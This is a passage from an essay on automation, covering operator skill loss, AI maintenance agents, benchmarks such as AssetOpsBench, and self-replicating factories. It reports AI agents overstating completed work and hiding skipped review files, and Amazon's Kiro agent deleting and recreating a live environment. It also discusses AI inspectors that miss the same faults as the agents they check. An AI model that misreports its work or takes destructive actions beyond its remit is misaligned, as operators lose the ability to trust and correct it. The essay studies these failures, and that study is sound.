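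Alarms work for faults that somebody has foreseen. A firm might ask an AI model to look out for the rest, but models can also miss problems they weren't asked about. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four language models on 64 descriptions of medical scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. In a smaller test, an independent check with an open-ended question found every omitted finding. These were medical texts, and newer models may do better, but a factory could easily use the same remedy by asking a second model what else looks wrong.

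### Experiments on a simulated plant

Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and their colleagues in Bochum, Germany, have run the skill-loss experiments that come closest to production. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 students to start up a simulated plant that turns waste water into clean water and gas. The basic start-up had 13 steps, such as setting a valve, waiting for a tank to fill to 200 litres and switching on a heater. Students had three or four minutes to finish it and had to check a tank level every 50 seconds.

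The experiment had three versions, with 80 students in each. In the first, the sequence was always the same. In the second, the last steps depended on temperature readings. In the third, students had to run a second, shorter sequence at the same time.

Training took two hours, and the baseline was each student's best result in four unaided runs. Two weeks later, the students started the plant again without help. A quarter of them had done nothing in between. The others had each had one refresher of about 30 minutes, a week after the training:

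- Practice meant four start-ups with the manual at hand.
- The skill test was a single unaided start-up, and the instructions told students that a small town's water supply depended on it.
- Symbolic rehearsal meant computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant.

The table shows mistakes as a share of all possible mistakes, averaged over the three versions, and how much of its baseline output each group kept.

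| Refresher | Mistakes after training | Mistakes two weeks later | Output kept: fixed sequence | Output kept: depends on readings | Output kept: two sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 61% | 25% | 5% | 9% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 20% | 48% | unclear | 0.2% | 34% |
| Skill test | 22% | 49% | 37% | 39% | 33% |
| Practice | 19% | 32% | 63% | 28% | 68% |

(One figure is unclear because the published baseline looks like a misprint. It is lower than the minimum output that students needed to stay in the study.)

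These are large losses for two weeks, but the output figures exaggerate them because they compare the best of four runs with a single first attempt. A few wrong steps can also stop the plant from producing anything before time runs out. In the second version, one of the 19 students without a refresher made 274 litres of gas, while the other 18 averaged less than five. Mistakes are a less extreme measure of the loss, and they roughly tripled without a refresher.

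Practice worked best overall. When Frank and Kluge pooled the three versions, the practice group made significantly fewer mistakes than the skill-test group. Symbolic rehearsal prevented about as many mistakes as the skill test, but in the second version 17 of the 18 students who had rehearsed this way produced no gas, perhaps because they remembered the steps but not the timing.

Frank and Kluge nevertheless suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but their procedure gives little support for this. Both refreshers took about 30 minutes, and four people could practise together, while the skill test needed an experimenter for each student. The reason practice did better is also unclear, because the practice group completed four start-ups and the skill-test group only one.

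The students were beginners, and Frank and Kluge expect job experience to slow the loss somewhat but not prevent it. They also cite a theory that people keep what they have learned but lose access to it, which would make relearning quicker than learning. An older experiment with 538 students fits this theory. According to a review by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, the students with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old level. But extra training may not protect a skill for long. In another experiment in the review, 465 students trained for one or eight hours on a task that involved tracking a target. After two years without practice, the two groups performed equally well.

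Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports that people retain a complex skill better when they get feedback during initial training and when tools direct their eyes to the relevant information.

For a factory, the spacing of practice may matter as much as the amount. The two days a year in the car-plant example come to 32 half-hour sessions, enough to refresh one procedure every 11 days, which is close to the interval in the Bochum experiments. If a technician has 20 rare procedures to remember, each gets a session only about every seven and a half months, and these experiments cannot show whether that would be enough. A firm would probably have to choose the few procedures that matter most and write good instructions for the others.

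### Trainees and operators in chemical companies

In *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!*, Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge (2025) tested a refresher with 27 trainees at Merck KGaA, a German chemical and pharmaceutical company. The trainees worked in a virtual-reality copy of a real plant that makes n-butyllithium, an organometallic compound. In one emergency, a container overheats and explodes unless the trainee acts within two minutes. About three and a half weeks after the first session, 13 of them repeated the stage with this emergency.

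Six weeks after the first session, 24 trainees came back for a final test. Those who had taken the refresher dealt with the emergency in 16 seconds on average, and the others in 38. The refresher group also finished the whole stage in about 10 minutes instead of 16, but did no better on a written knowledge test.

This is good evidence that a short refresher makes people faster, but weak evidence of skill decay. Even the trainees without a refresher were well within the two-minute limit on average, and they completed a later stage faster than they had six weeks before. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the research, also reports fewer errors after the refresher, but in the longer German report the difference in errors was not statistically significant.

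The trainees also rated the exercise as less useful for their job over time, at about 4.2 on a five-point scale straight after the first session and about 3.2 six weeks later. Perhaps they hadn't needed the training in those weeks. If so, people who train for rare faults will tend to see the training as wasteful, and a manager who relies on their feedback may cut it.

Younger staff may never acquire some of these skills. *Kompetent für den Ernstfall?!* (Conein, Felkl and Blum, 2025), from the same German project, examines how chemical and pharmaceutical technicians work. According to the summary by Vogel and colleagues, technicians learn to handle unusual situations partly through their senses and through direct contact with the equipment. As automation increases, younger employees often get no chance to learn this way. Bainbridge reported the same worry in 1983. Refresher training cannot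 restore experience they never had, so these employees need time with the equipment, or a good substitute for it, in their first years.

Airlines and other high-risk industries already have standard refresher training, some of it compulsory, but Vogel and colleagues found hardly any comparable training in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries. Nobody in the Bochum or Merck experiments had to find and repair a broken machine, so the evidence on maintenance technicians is even less direct.

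### Pilots, endoscopists and programmers

Airline pilots are useful to study because they learned to fly by hand and now mostly supervise an autopilot. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

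This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected hand skills to fade as well. Pilots have practised far more than the students in the tracking experiment, which probably makes their hand skills last longer. If technicians are similar, somebody who has replaced hundreds of motors will still be able to replace one after a year without doing so, but may be slower to work out which motor has failed. In that case, refreshers for experienced staff should concentrate on diagnosis. However, Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much skill the pilots had lost.

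*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible polyps during examinations of the bowel. It compares examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

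The doctors may have searched less carefully once they were used to the AI pointing things out, which would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill. Experienced doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. The comparison was also observational, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop in detection.

In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the programming equivalent of fault-finding. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers who asked it for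 explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last. But Bainbridge similarly argued that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves, even though the plant keeps them there to do that.

| Evidence | Main effect | How far it carries over to a factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
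| Frank and Kluge | Losing a newly learned skill | Well for restarting a plant, but experienced staff probably lose less |
| Vogel and colleagues, Merck trial | Keeping a newly learned skill | Well for rehearsed emergencies, but only for one process |
| Conein and colleagues | Never acquiring a skill | Directly for chemical plants |
| Parasuraman and Manzey | Failing to pay attention | Well where one person watches several machines |
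| Casner and colleagues | Losing a skill once held | Fairly well for diagnosis by experienced technicians |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Losing a skill or paying less attention | Fairly well for visual inspection with AI help |
| Shen and Tamkin | Never acquiring a skill | Plausibly for new technicians who follow AI instructions |

### When lost skills matter less

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, so nobody needs to be able to take control there. Some other failures develop within seconds, too fast for people to respond however much they practise. The plant then needs a reliable automatic response, and she argues against building the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The skill of taking over matters most when a process is hard to stop but leaves people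 a few minutes to act.

Most lights-out machining is of the first kind. A cell that jams at night can stop, and the factory loses a night's output. Such a factory still needs people who can find the fault, repair it and restart the line. Restarting is close to what the Bochum students had to do, and they forgot much of it in two weeks. Factory workers, however, can keep the manual beside the machine and usually have more than four minutes.

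Simulators can preserve some of the remaining skills. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she advises teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. Training can also become too familiar. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) found that pilots handled emergencies well when they occurred as they had in training, but less reliably when they came as a surprise.

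Automation may also reduce failures overall even if operators lose skill. Suppose the operators of a manual plant face 20 serious faults a year and handle 95% of them correctly, which leaves one failure a year. An automated plant deals with most faults by itself and passes two a year to its operators. If lack of practice cuts their success rate to 70%, the plant still has 0.6 failures a year. It would have more failures than the manual plant only if its operators failed more than half the time.

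This example uses invented numbers and counts all failures as equally damaging. If a failure in the automated plant does twice as much damage as one in the other plant, perhaps because it starts in an empty building, the automated plant is slightly worse off. Training that raised the success rate from 70% to 90% would cut the automated plant's failures from 0.6 to 0.2 a year, which would make it better off again even with the doubled damage.

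### Toyota's hand production

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift. Toyota has tried something similar for a different reason. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese factories where people did by hand what machines could do. At one plant in Toyota City, workers hammered hot metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran manager in charge, argued that people need the knowledge and skill to teach a machine before they can be its master.

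According to Bloomberg, what workers learned this way helped Toyota cut scrap in crankshaft production by 10% and make the production line 96% shorter than three years earlier. It is hard to know how much the hand work contributed, because the report doesn't compare the plant with a similar one that did without it, and a line can hardly shrink by 96% without new equipment or a new layout. The figures also measure process improvements rather than how well people cope with a breakdown, and skill at forging crankshafts didn't help when the disk filled up in 2023.

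Still, the idea is consistent with the findings from German chemical plants, where younger technicians lack direct experience of the equipment. It would also be fairly cheap to test. A company could randomly assign half of its new technicians to a few weeks of hand production, then compare how quickly the two groups find faults a year later.

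## AI agents as repairers: tests and incidents

If technicians lose practice at finding faults, a company could give some of that work to an AI agent. AssetOpsBench, a public test from IBM, measures how well agents do the desk work of maintenance, such as reading sensor records and preparing work orders. Companies that already use agents for other work mostly keep them under close human supervision. In December 2025, an outage at Amazon led to a dispute over whether an agent or its access settings caused it.

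### The steps of a repair job

Suppose a chiller, a machine that makes cold water to cool a data centre, starts using more power than usual. An agent reads its temperatures, water flow and repair history, and diagnoses a dirty condenser. It decides the condenser should be cleaned and writes a work order for a technician, though in other cases it would change a setting itself. Finally, it checks whether power use has fallen.

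Errors can enter at every step. A temperature sensor that has drifted by three degrees, for example, may give a wrong value that looks normal. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. During diagnosis, an agent can also misread good data or assert something it never looked up.

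At the action step, an AI agent can pick the wrong machine or repeat a correct action. In another test that Wang and colleagues cite, the confirmation of an action got lost, and agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Ordering a second pump only wastes money, but adding a chemical to the cooling water twice could damage the system.

Agents may also skip the final check. In 68% of runs in another study, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

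### How a wrong diagnosis survives

Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most of these runs, the error that led to the failure came early, typically about a fifth of the way through. In 74 runs, the agents kept the wrong belief and used it again later. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven. They often made a new plan, but it usually changed the next action without correcting the wrong belief.

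The same thing could happen with the chiller. Suppose the real fault is a stuck valve. The first agent writes "dirty condenser" in its notes, a second agent reads the notes and orders a cleaning, and a third confirms that the cleaning was done. The valve's position was in the sensor data, but no agent looked at it again after the first step.

The tasks in this study were answering questions and programming, not maintenance. The study also covers only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents correct their own errors. Runs in which they did so in time would probably have succeeded and been left out. Claude, an AI model, classified the errors, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely human annotators would agree with it.

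There is stronger evidence that one error makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that put wrong earlier answers into a model's history and found that its later answers became less accurate. Edits by a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. (Part of that gap may simply reflect harder tasks.)

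An agent's ability to recover from errors matters a lot on long jobs. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each further step with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure. An agent that never corrects its errors gets through 100 steps without such a failure about 10% of the time. If it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step, its success rate rises to about 60%.

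Wang and colleagues judged that going back to a saved earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

### What AssetOpsBench measures

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes 141 tasks involving data-centre equipment, mainly four chillers and two air handling units. The team developed the tasks with reliability engineers over 18 months. Agents can search 2.3 million sensor readings, about 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years, and records of how such machines fail. One specialist agent is enough for 99 of the tasks, while the other 42 need several working together.

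One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use in a particular week. The power readings for the days before are all zero because the chiller was off, so an agent should answer that there isn't enough data for a forecast, and it fails if it confidently gives a number.

Another AI model reads the record of each run and scores whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified its result. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 did best of the seven models tested when agents chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, completing 65% of tasks. When it had to plan the whole job in advance, it completed 38%, and no model completed more than 46%. This drop would be expected if the readings often contradict the first plan.

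Letting agents ask each other for clarification raised the score of Meta's llama-4-maverick from 59% to 66%, or about ten more tasks. Organising a repair was much harder than diagnosing a fault, at least for small models. One small IBM model completed 18 of 22 tasks about failure modes but only 2 of 36 about work orders.

Patel and colleagues also searched 881 runs for new kinds of failure. They found 122 cases in which agents overstated what they had completed and 160 in which they recovered badly from an error. In a factory, an agent that overstates what it has completed could close a work order on a machine that is still broken.

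Results varied widely between types of equipment. On 42 extra tasks from a system already in production use, more than 90% of the answers were correct. On 15 tasks about compressor faults in metro trains, agents completed four (26.7%). The 65% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular plant, and a company would need to test an agent on its own machines.

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks and that gpt-4.1 still led the 2026 leaderboard at about 65%. But gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining several data sources or working out how pieces of equipment are connected. Organising the data better might help with these tasks as much as a better model would.

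### From work orders to actual repairs

Tasks in AssetOpsBench end with an answer, a forecast or a work order, so a person still has to do the physical repair. The cell for dismantling car batteries described earlier handles real screws, but it pauses for a remote operator when a screw is corroded or broken.

AI systems can already find and repair security flaws in software on their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 competition, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, that allowed no human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for most of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

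Repairs are unusually easy to test in software because a system can copy the program, try a repair on the copy and discard the copy if the repair fails. A factory can't copy a broken press in this way. A simulation could partly substitute for a copy, but only for faults that it models correctly.

### How much human review agents get, and need

Most companies keep their agents on a short lead. For Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, people who build agents answered questions about 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. (Only some of the respondents answered each question: 60 for the first figure and 31 for the second.)

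The survey ran from July to October 2025 and mostly reached the researchers' own professional networks. The most common uses were in finance, technology and corporate services, so it provides little direct evidence about factories, and companies may have loosened their limits since. Some of the systems described in the accompanying interviews do work that resembles maintenance, though. One agent that looks after software services has read-only access to the live system, so it writes bug reports for engineers. Another proposes actions that engineers carry out.

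A limit of ten steps makes sense if errors accumulate as they do on the line of 50 stations. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time and a run of a hundred only 37%. But with a check every ten steps, some errors would still cause a visible failure before the next check. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues measured in steps, the first error came a median of 5.5 steps before the visible failure. A check every ten steps would fall within a gap of that length only about half the time.

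How much review an agent needs depends on its accuracy and on how well it can tell when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases that required auditing a patient's medical record. The agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a policy determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases people must review to reach 76% |
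| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The difference probably arose because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors. For example, two agents might each get 27 of 100 diagnoses wrong. If the first agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, a technician has to review about 37 diagnoses to find ten wrong ones. If half of the second agent's 20 least confident diagnoses are wrong, reviewing those 20 is enough. At a plant with 1,000 diagnoses a month, reviewing 29.6% of them instead of 39.2% saves 96 reviews, or 24 hours of work at 15 minutes per review.

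These review rates are surprisingly high for such a small gain. If reviewers were perfect, checking a random 12% of cases would raise GPT-5.4 from 72.8% to 76%. Chatrath and colleagues need more review because they require statistical evidence that the system will meet the target on new cases, and probably also because they do not assume that reviewers are perfect. A target of 76% would be far too low for most repairs, and a higher one would presumably need still more review.

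### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so newer models are hard to measure. Wang and colleagues quote a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability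 advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months for the 80% horizon.

The table shows how quickly the task length shrinks as the required success rate rises, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The first column of results assumes the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The second assumes the model has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. Both are simple illustrations, not METR's measurements.

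| Required success rate | Odds halve when length doubles | Constant chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two days might therefore be reliable enough to leave alone for only about ten minutes. That success rate can still be useful if a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to spot, as with the security repairs in the DARPA competition, but it is much less useful if a failed attempt leaves a machine in pieces. METR's measurements come mainly from software tasks, and time horizons for work on physical machines are probably shorter.

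### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at AWS. According to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh's summary for Reuters, AWS engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes in December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access to a system for 13 hours. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, adds that Kiro was working without human intervention and attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter. Three employees also said that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage.

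Amazon disputed much of this. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

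An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks for permission before taking any action, but that the engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Overly broad permissions would explain how Kiro could delete a live system, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, though an experienced one would probably have looked for a smaller fix first. Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible way to repair a test system, and an agent may lack the information that customers depend on the system it is repairing.

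Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, among other safeguards. This would help whichever account of the outage is right. It also brings a person back into the process, which sacrifices some of the speed that makes an agent attractive. The outage was tiny compared with the AWS failure of October 2025, and a single case cannot show whether agents make such mistakes more often than people. Amazon would have to publish how many changes agents and people each make, and how many go wrong, to show that.

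Other companies have similar gaps in their reviews. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells software for checking code.

### Why a second AI may miss the same fault

A company could have one agent plan a repair and a second inspect the result. This works well only if the second agent tends to be right where the first is wrong. Ghanem, who writes about AI systems that build, defend and test software, expresses the problem with a formula that applies equally to repairs:

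probability that an error escapes = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The error rate is the share of jobs the repairer gets wrong, and the miss rate is the share of those errors the inspector overlooks. The covariance is positive when the repairer tends to make errors on the same jobs where the inspector tends to overlook them.

Suppose a tenth of all faults are unusual. The repairer misdiagnoses 2% of ordinary faults and 80% of unusual ones, or 9.8% of all faults. The inspector overlooks wrong diagnoses at the same rates. If their errors were unrelated, about one job in 100 would end with an undetected error. But both often fail on the same unusual faults, so the figure is 6.4%, or about one job in 16.

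Ghanem also proposes a way to measure this. A company gives the inspector two sets of errors, one made by the repairer and one from an independent source, and compares the share the inspector misses in each. In the example, the inspector misses 66% of the repairer's errors and 9.8% of the others, a ratio of 6.7. A fully independent check would have a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means the check is less independent.

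Several studies that Ghanem cites suggest that AI models share errors. Nine models generated roughly 331,000 programs, at least 62% of which had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of mistake. In two 2026 preprints, coding agents working separately often failed in the same way. Another study found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so better models may not solve the problem.

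People share errors too. In a well-known experiment, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Nobody has yet measured whether AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together, and Ghanem presents that as a hypothesis. Applying it to repairers and inspectors in factories is a further extrapolation.

AssetOpsBench may have a mild version of this problem. Its main judge, llama-4-maverick, was also one of the models under test, and Ghanem cites research showing that models favour their own output. Patel and colleagues had good reason to choose llama-4-maverick as the judge, since it agreed with human experts better than gpt-4.1 did. But it later scored 66% to gpt-4.1's 65%, a difference of one or two tasks that a slight bias could explain.

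Buying the second agent from another company helps only partly, because companies train their models on much of the same public data. Two agents that read the same faulty sensor will also share its error, however different their models are. A different kind of check is usually better, such as a pressure test after a pump repair, which does not depend on a language model's output. The test still depends on the specification, so if the work order gives the wrong pressure, the wrong repair will pass.

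Giving the inspector evidence that the repairer did not use also helps. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the ignored evidence could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, although they did not rerun the tasks to test this. Ideally, the inspector should form its own diagnosis before it sees the repairer's. Ghanem makes the same point about human reviewers, whose judgement stops being independent once they have read the machine's verdict, a problem that complacency makes worse.

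### Hazards outside the instructions

Two agents can also miss the same problem because a company gave them the same narrow instructions. In Shin's test with medical scans, described earlier, models given a narrow task left out a second, life-threatening finding in 47% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. In a factory, an agent told to inspect a bearing might similarly fail to report coolant dripping onto a nearby electrical cabinet.

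Adding a second agent with the same instructions would not reliably fix this. Even if the two agents' omissions were independent, both would leave out the hazard 22% of the time at the best model's rate and 85% at the worst model's. The true figures are probably higher because both agents share the instructions that cause the omission.

The open question suggested earlier is a better remedy, but it will cause some false alarms. If a plant carries out 1,000 inspections a month and 5% of them produce a false alarm, technicians have 50 extra alarms to check. At ten minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours a month, which is worthwhile if asking the question prevents even one electrical fire.

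## How fast machines that build machines could multiply

Machines that could build and repair their own kind without people could multiply exponentially, because each new machine would help make more. The usual measure of this growth is the doubling time, which is how long the stock of machines takes to double. A stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, compared with only 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

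### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. An ordinary automated factory there would eventually wear out or use up the ore around it, and sending people to rebuild it would be expensive and dangerous. The design, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), starts from a 100-tonne "seed" with eight subsystems.

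| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transponder network | Helps mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, carry and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements from the soil | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | Makes parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, puts machines together and repairs them | 6–7 |
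| Computers | Control production and repair | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |

The masses add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so 100 tonnes is plausible but far from exact. The team chose that figure partly because it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It also chose one year as a trial design target for the replication time, then estimated the equipment needed to make 100 tonnes of the factory's own components in that time.

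The seed would spend its first working year unpacking. If every factory then built one copy of itself a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. Growth is faster if all the factories cooperate on each new copy, because two factories finish a copy in six months, three in four months, and so on. The number of factories then doubles about every eight months and would reach about 12,400 after ten working years, with a combined output of 1.2 million tonnes a year. However, each working year takes two calendar years in the team's table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night.

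Self-replication makes the biggest difference to very large jobs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, cites an earlier NASA working group that wanted a million tonnes of solar cells made on the Moon. A 100-tonne plant that could not replicate would need 6,000 years. If the number of plants instead doubled every year for 12 years, the resulting 4,096 could finish the job in another year and a half.

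### Closure and the last few per cent

All of this depends on closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath also include information, since a factory that needs people on Earth to control it is not fully self-replicating. They still considered such a factory workable, along with one whose computer handles routine work under human supervision.

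A system can have closure at one step but not at the others. Freitas and Merkle write that FANUC's robots can assemble robots like themselves "given parts". The humanoid factories that UBTECH and XPENG opened in 2026 are also mainly assembly plants. A factory with parts closure would also have to make the motors, gears and circuit boards, then the machines that make those, and so on.

This chain can end. Suppose a factory starts with a list of 1,000 kinds of part, and the equipment needed to make each kind adds an average of 0.5 new kinds to the list. The list then grows to 2,000 and stops. If the average is 0.9, it stops at 10,000. If the average is 1 or more, it never stops, and closure is impossible. The world economy as a whole has closure, since people and machines together make everything they use, but Freitas and Gilbreath did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could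 be.

The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of new machinery. If a tenth of the machinery is aluminium, 1.6 kg of soil provides enough, because the soil is 6.8% aluminium and the team assumed the factory could extract 93% of it. If 1% of the machinery is copper, the factory needs about 750 kg of soil, because the soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper.

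The last few per cent of materials closure therefore take much more soil than the rest. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, full closure would take 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. A lunar design limited to 18 elements would need only 45 kg. Both designs, and a third with 28 elements, passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kg. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth. They called these imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Earlier studies had found 90–96% closure attainable, but for space factories that did not replicate.

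If factories must import even 4% of the mass of each new copy, a fixed supply of imports eventually stops their growth from being exponential. Suppose each new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes of imported chips and bearings, and Earth can send 400 tonnes a year. The number of factories can double every year at first, but they can never build more than 100 copies a year. After 20 years there would be about 1,400 factories, compared with about a million if they made all their own parts (full closure). Raising closure from 96% to 99% would raise the limit to 400 copies a year and the total after 20 years to about 4,900. In both cases growth becomes linear within ten years.

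On Earth, the supply of imported parts can grow too, because the chip and bearing factories can expand. But if that supply doubles only every five years, a robot industry that depends on it will also double only every five years in the long run.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. They use "industrial explosion" to mean runaway growth in physical output as robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to begin after AI has automated most mental work, and to feed back into AI development by supplying more energy and computing power.

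Davidson and Hadshar divide this growth into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output (twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs). In the second, robots replace the workers and output can keep doubling. In the third, very small machines build things much faster than large ones can. The second stage is the one that concerns factories, and they estimate its initial doubling time in two ways.

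**From the value of factories.** In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. (The note prints billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) If manufacturers produced nothing but new capital, they would need

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

to make as much as they already had. If each new machine started work at once, compounding would cut this to about 1.4 years, just as cooperation speeds up the lunar factories.

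Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Labour accounts for very roughly half of production costs, and robots would cost something too, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also expect AI control to make factories two to four times as productive, which gives a doubling time of about six months to a year.

Many expensive plants, such as steelworks and chip factories, already run around the clock, which weakens the argument about night work. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, which would have to double too. If half the cost of a new machine came from industries that need $4 of capital for each dollar of yearly value added, the starting figure would be about three years instead of two.

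**From the cost of a robot.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider this too fast. Today's robot makers can spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, but if the stock of robots doubled in five months, each factory would have to pay for itself in five months, making its cost per robot 24 times as high. Building factories quickly would also cost more. They therefore estimate a doubling time of one to two years. Their adjustment seems reasonable. If factories account for $20,000 of a robot's current price, the doubling time at which robots can pay for both themselves and their factories is about 1.1 years. At $50,000, it is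 about 1.6 years.

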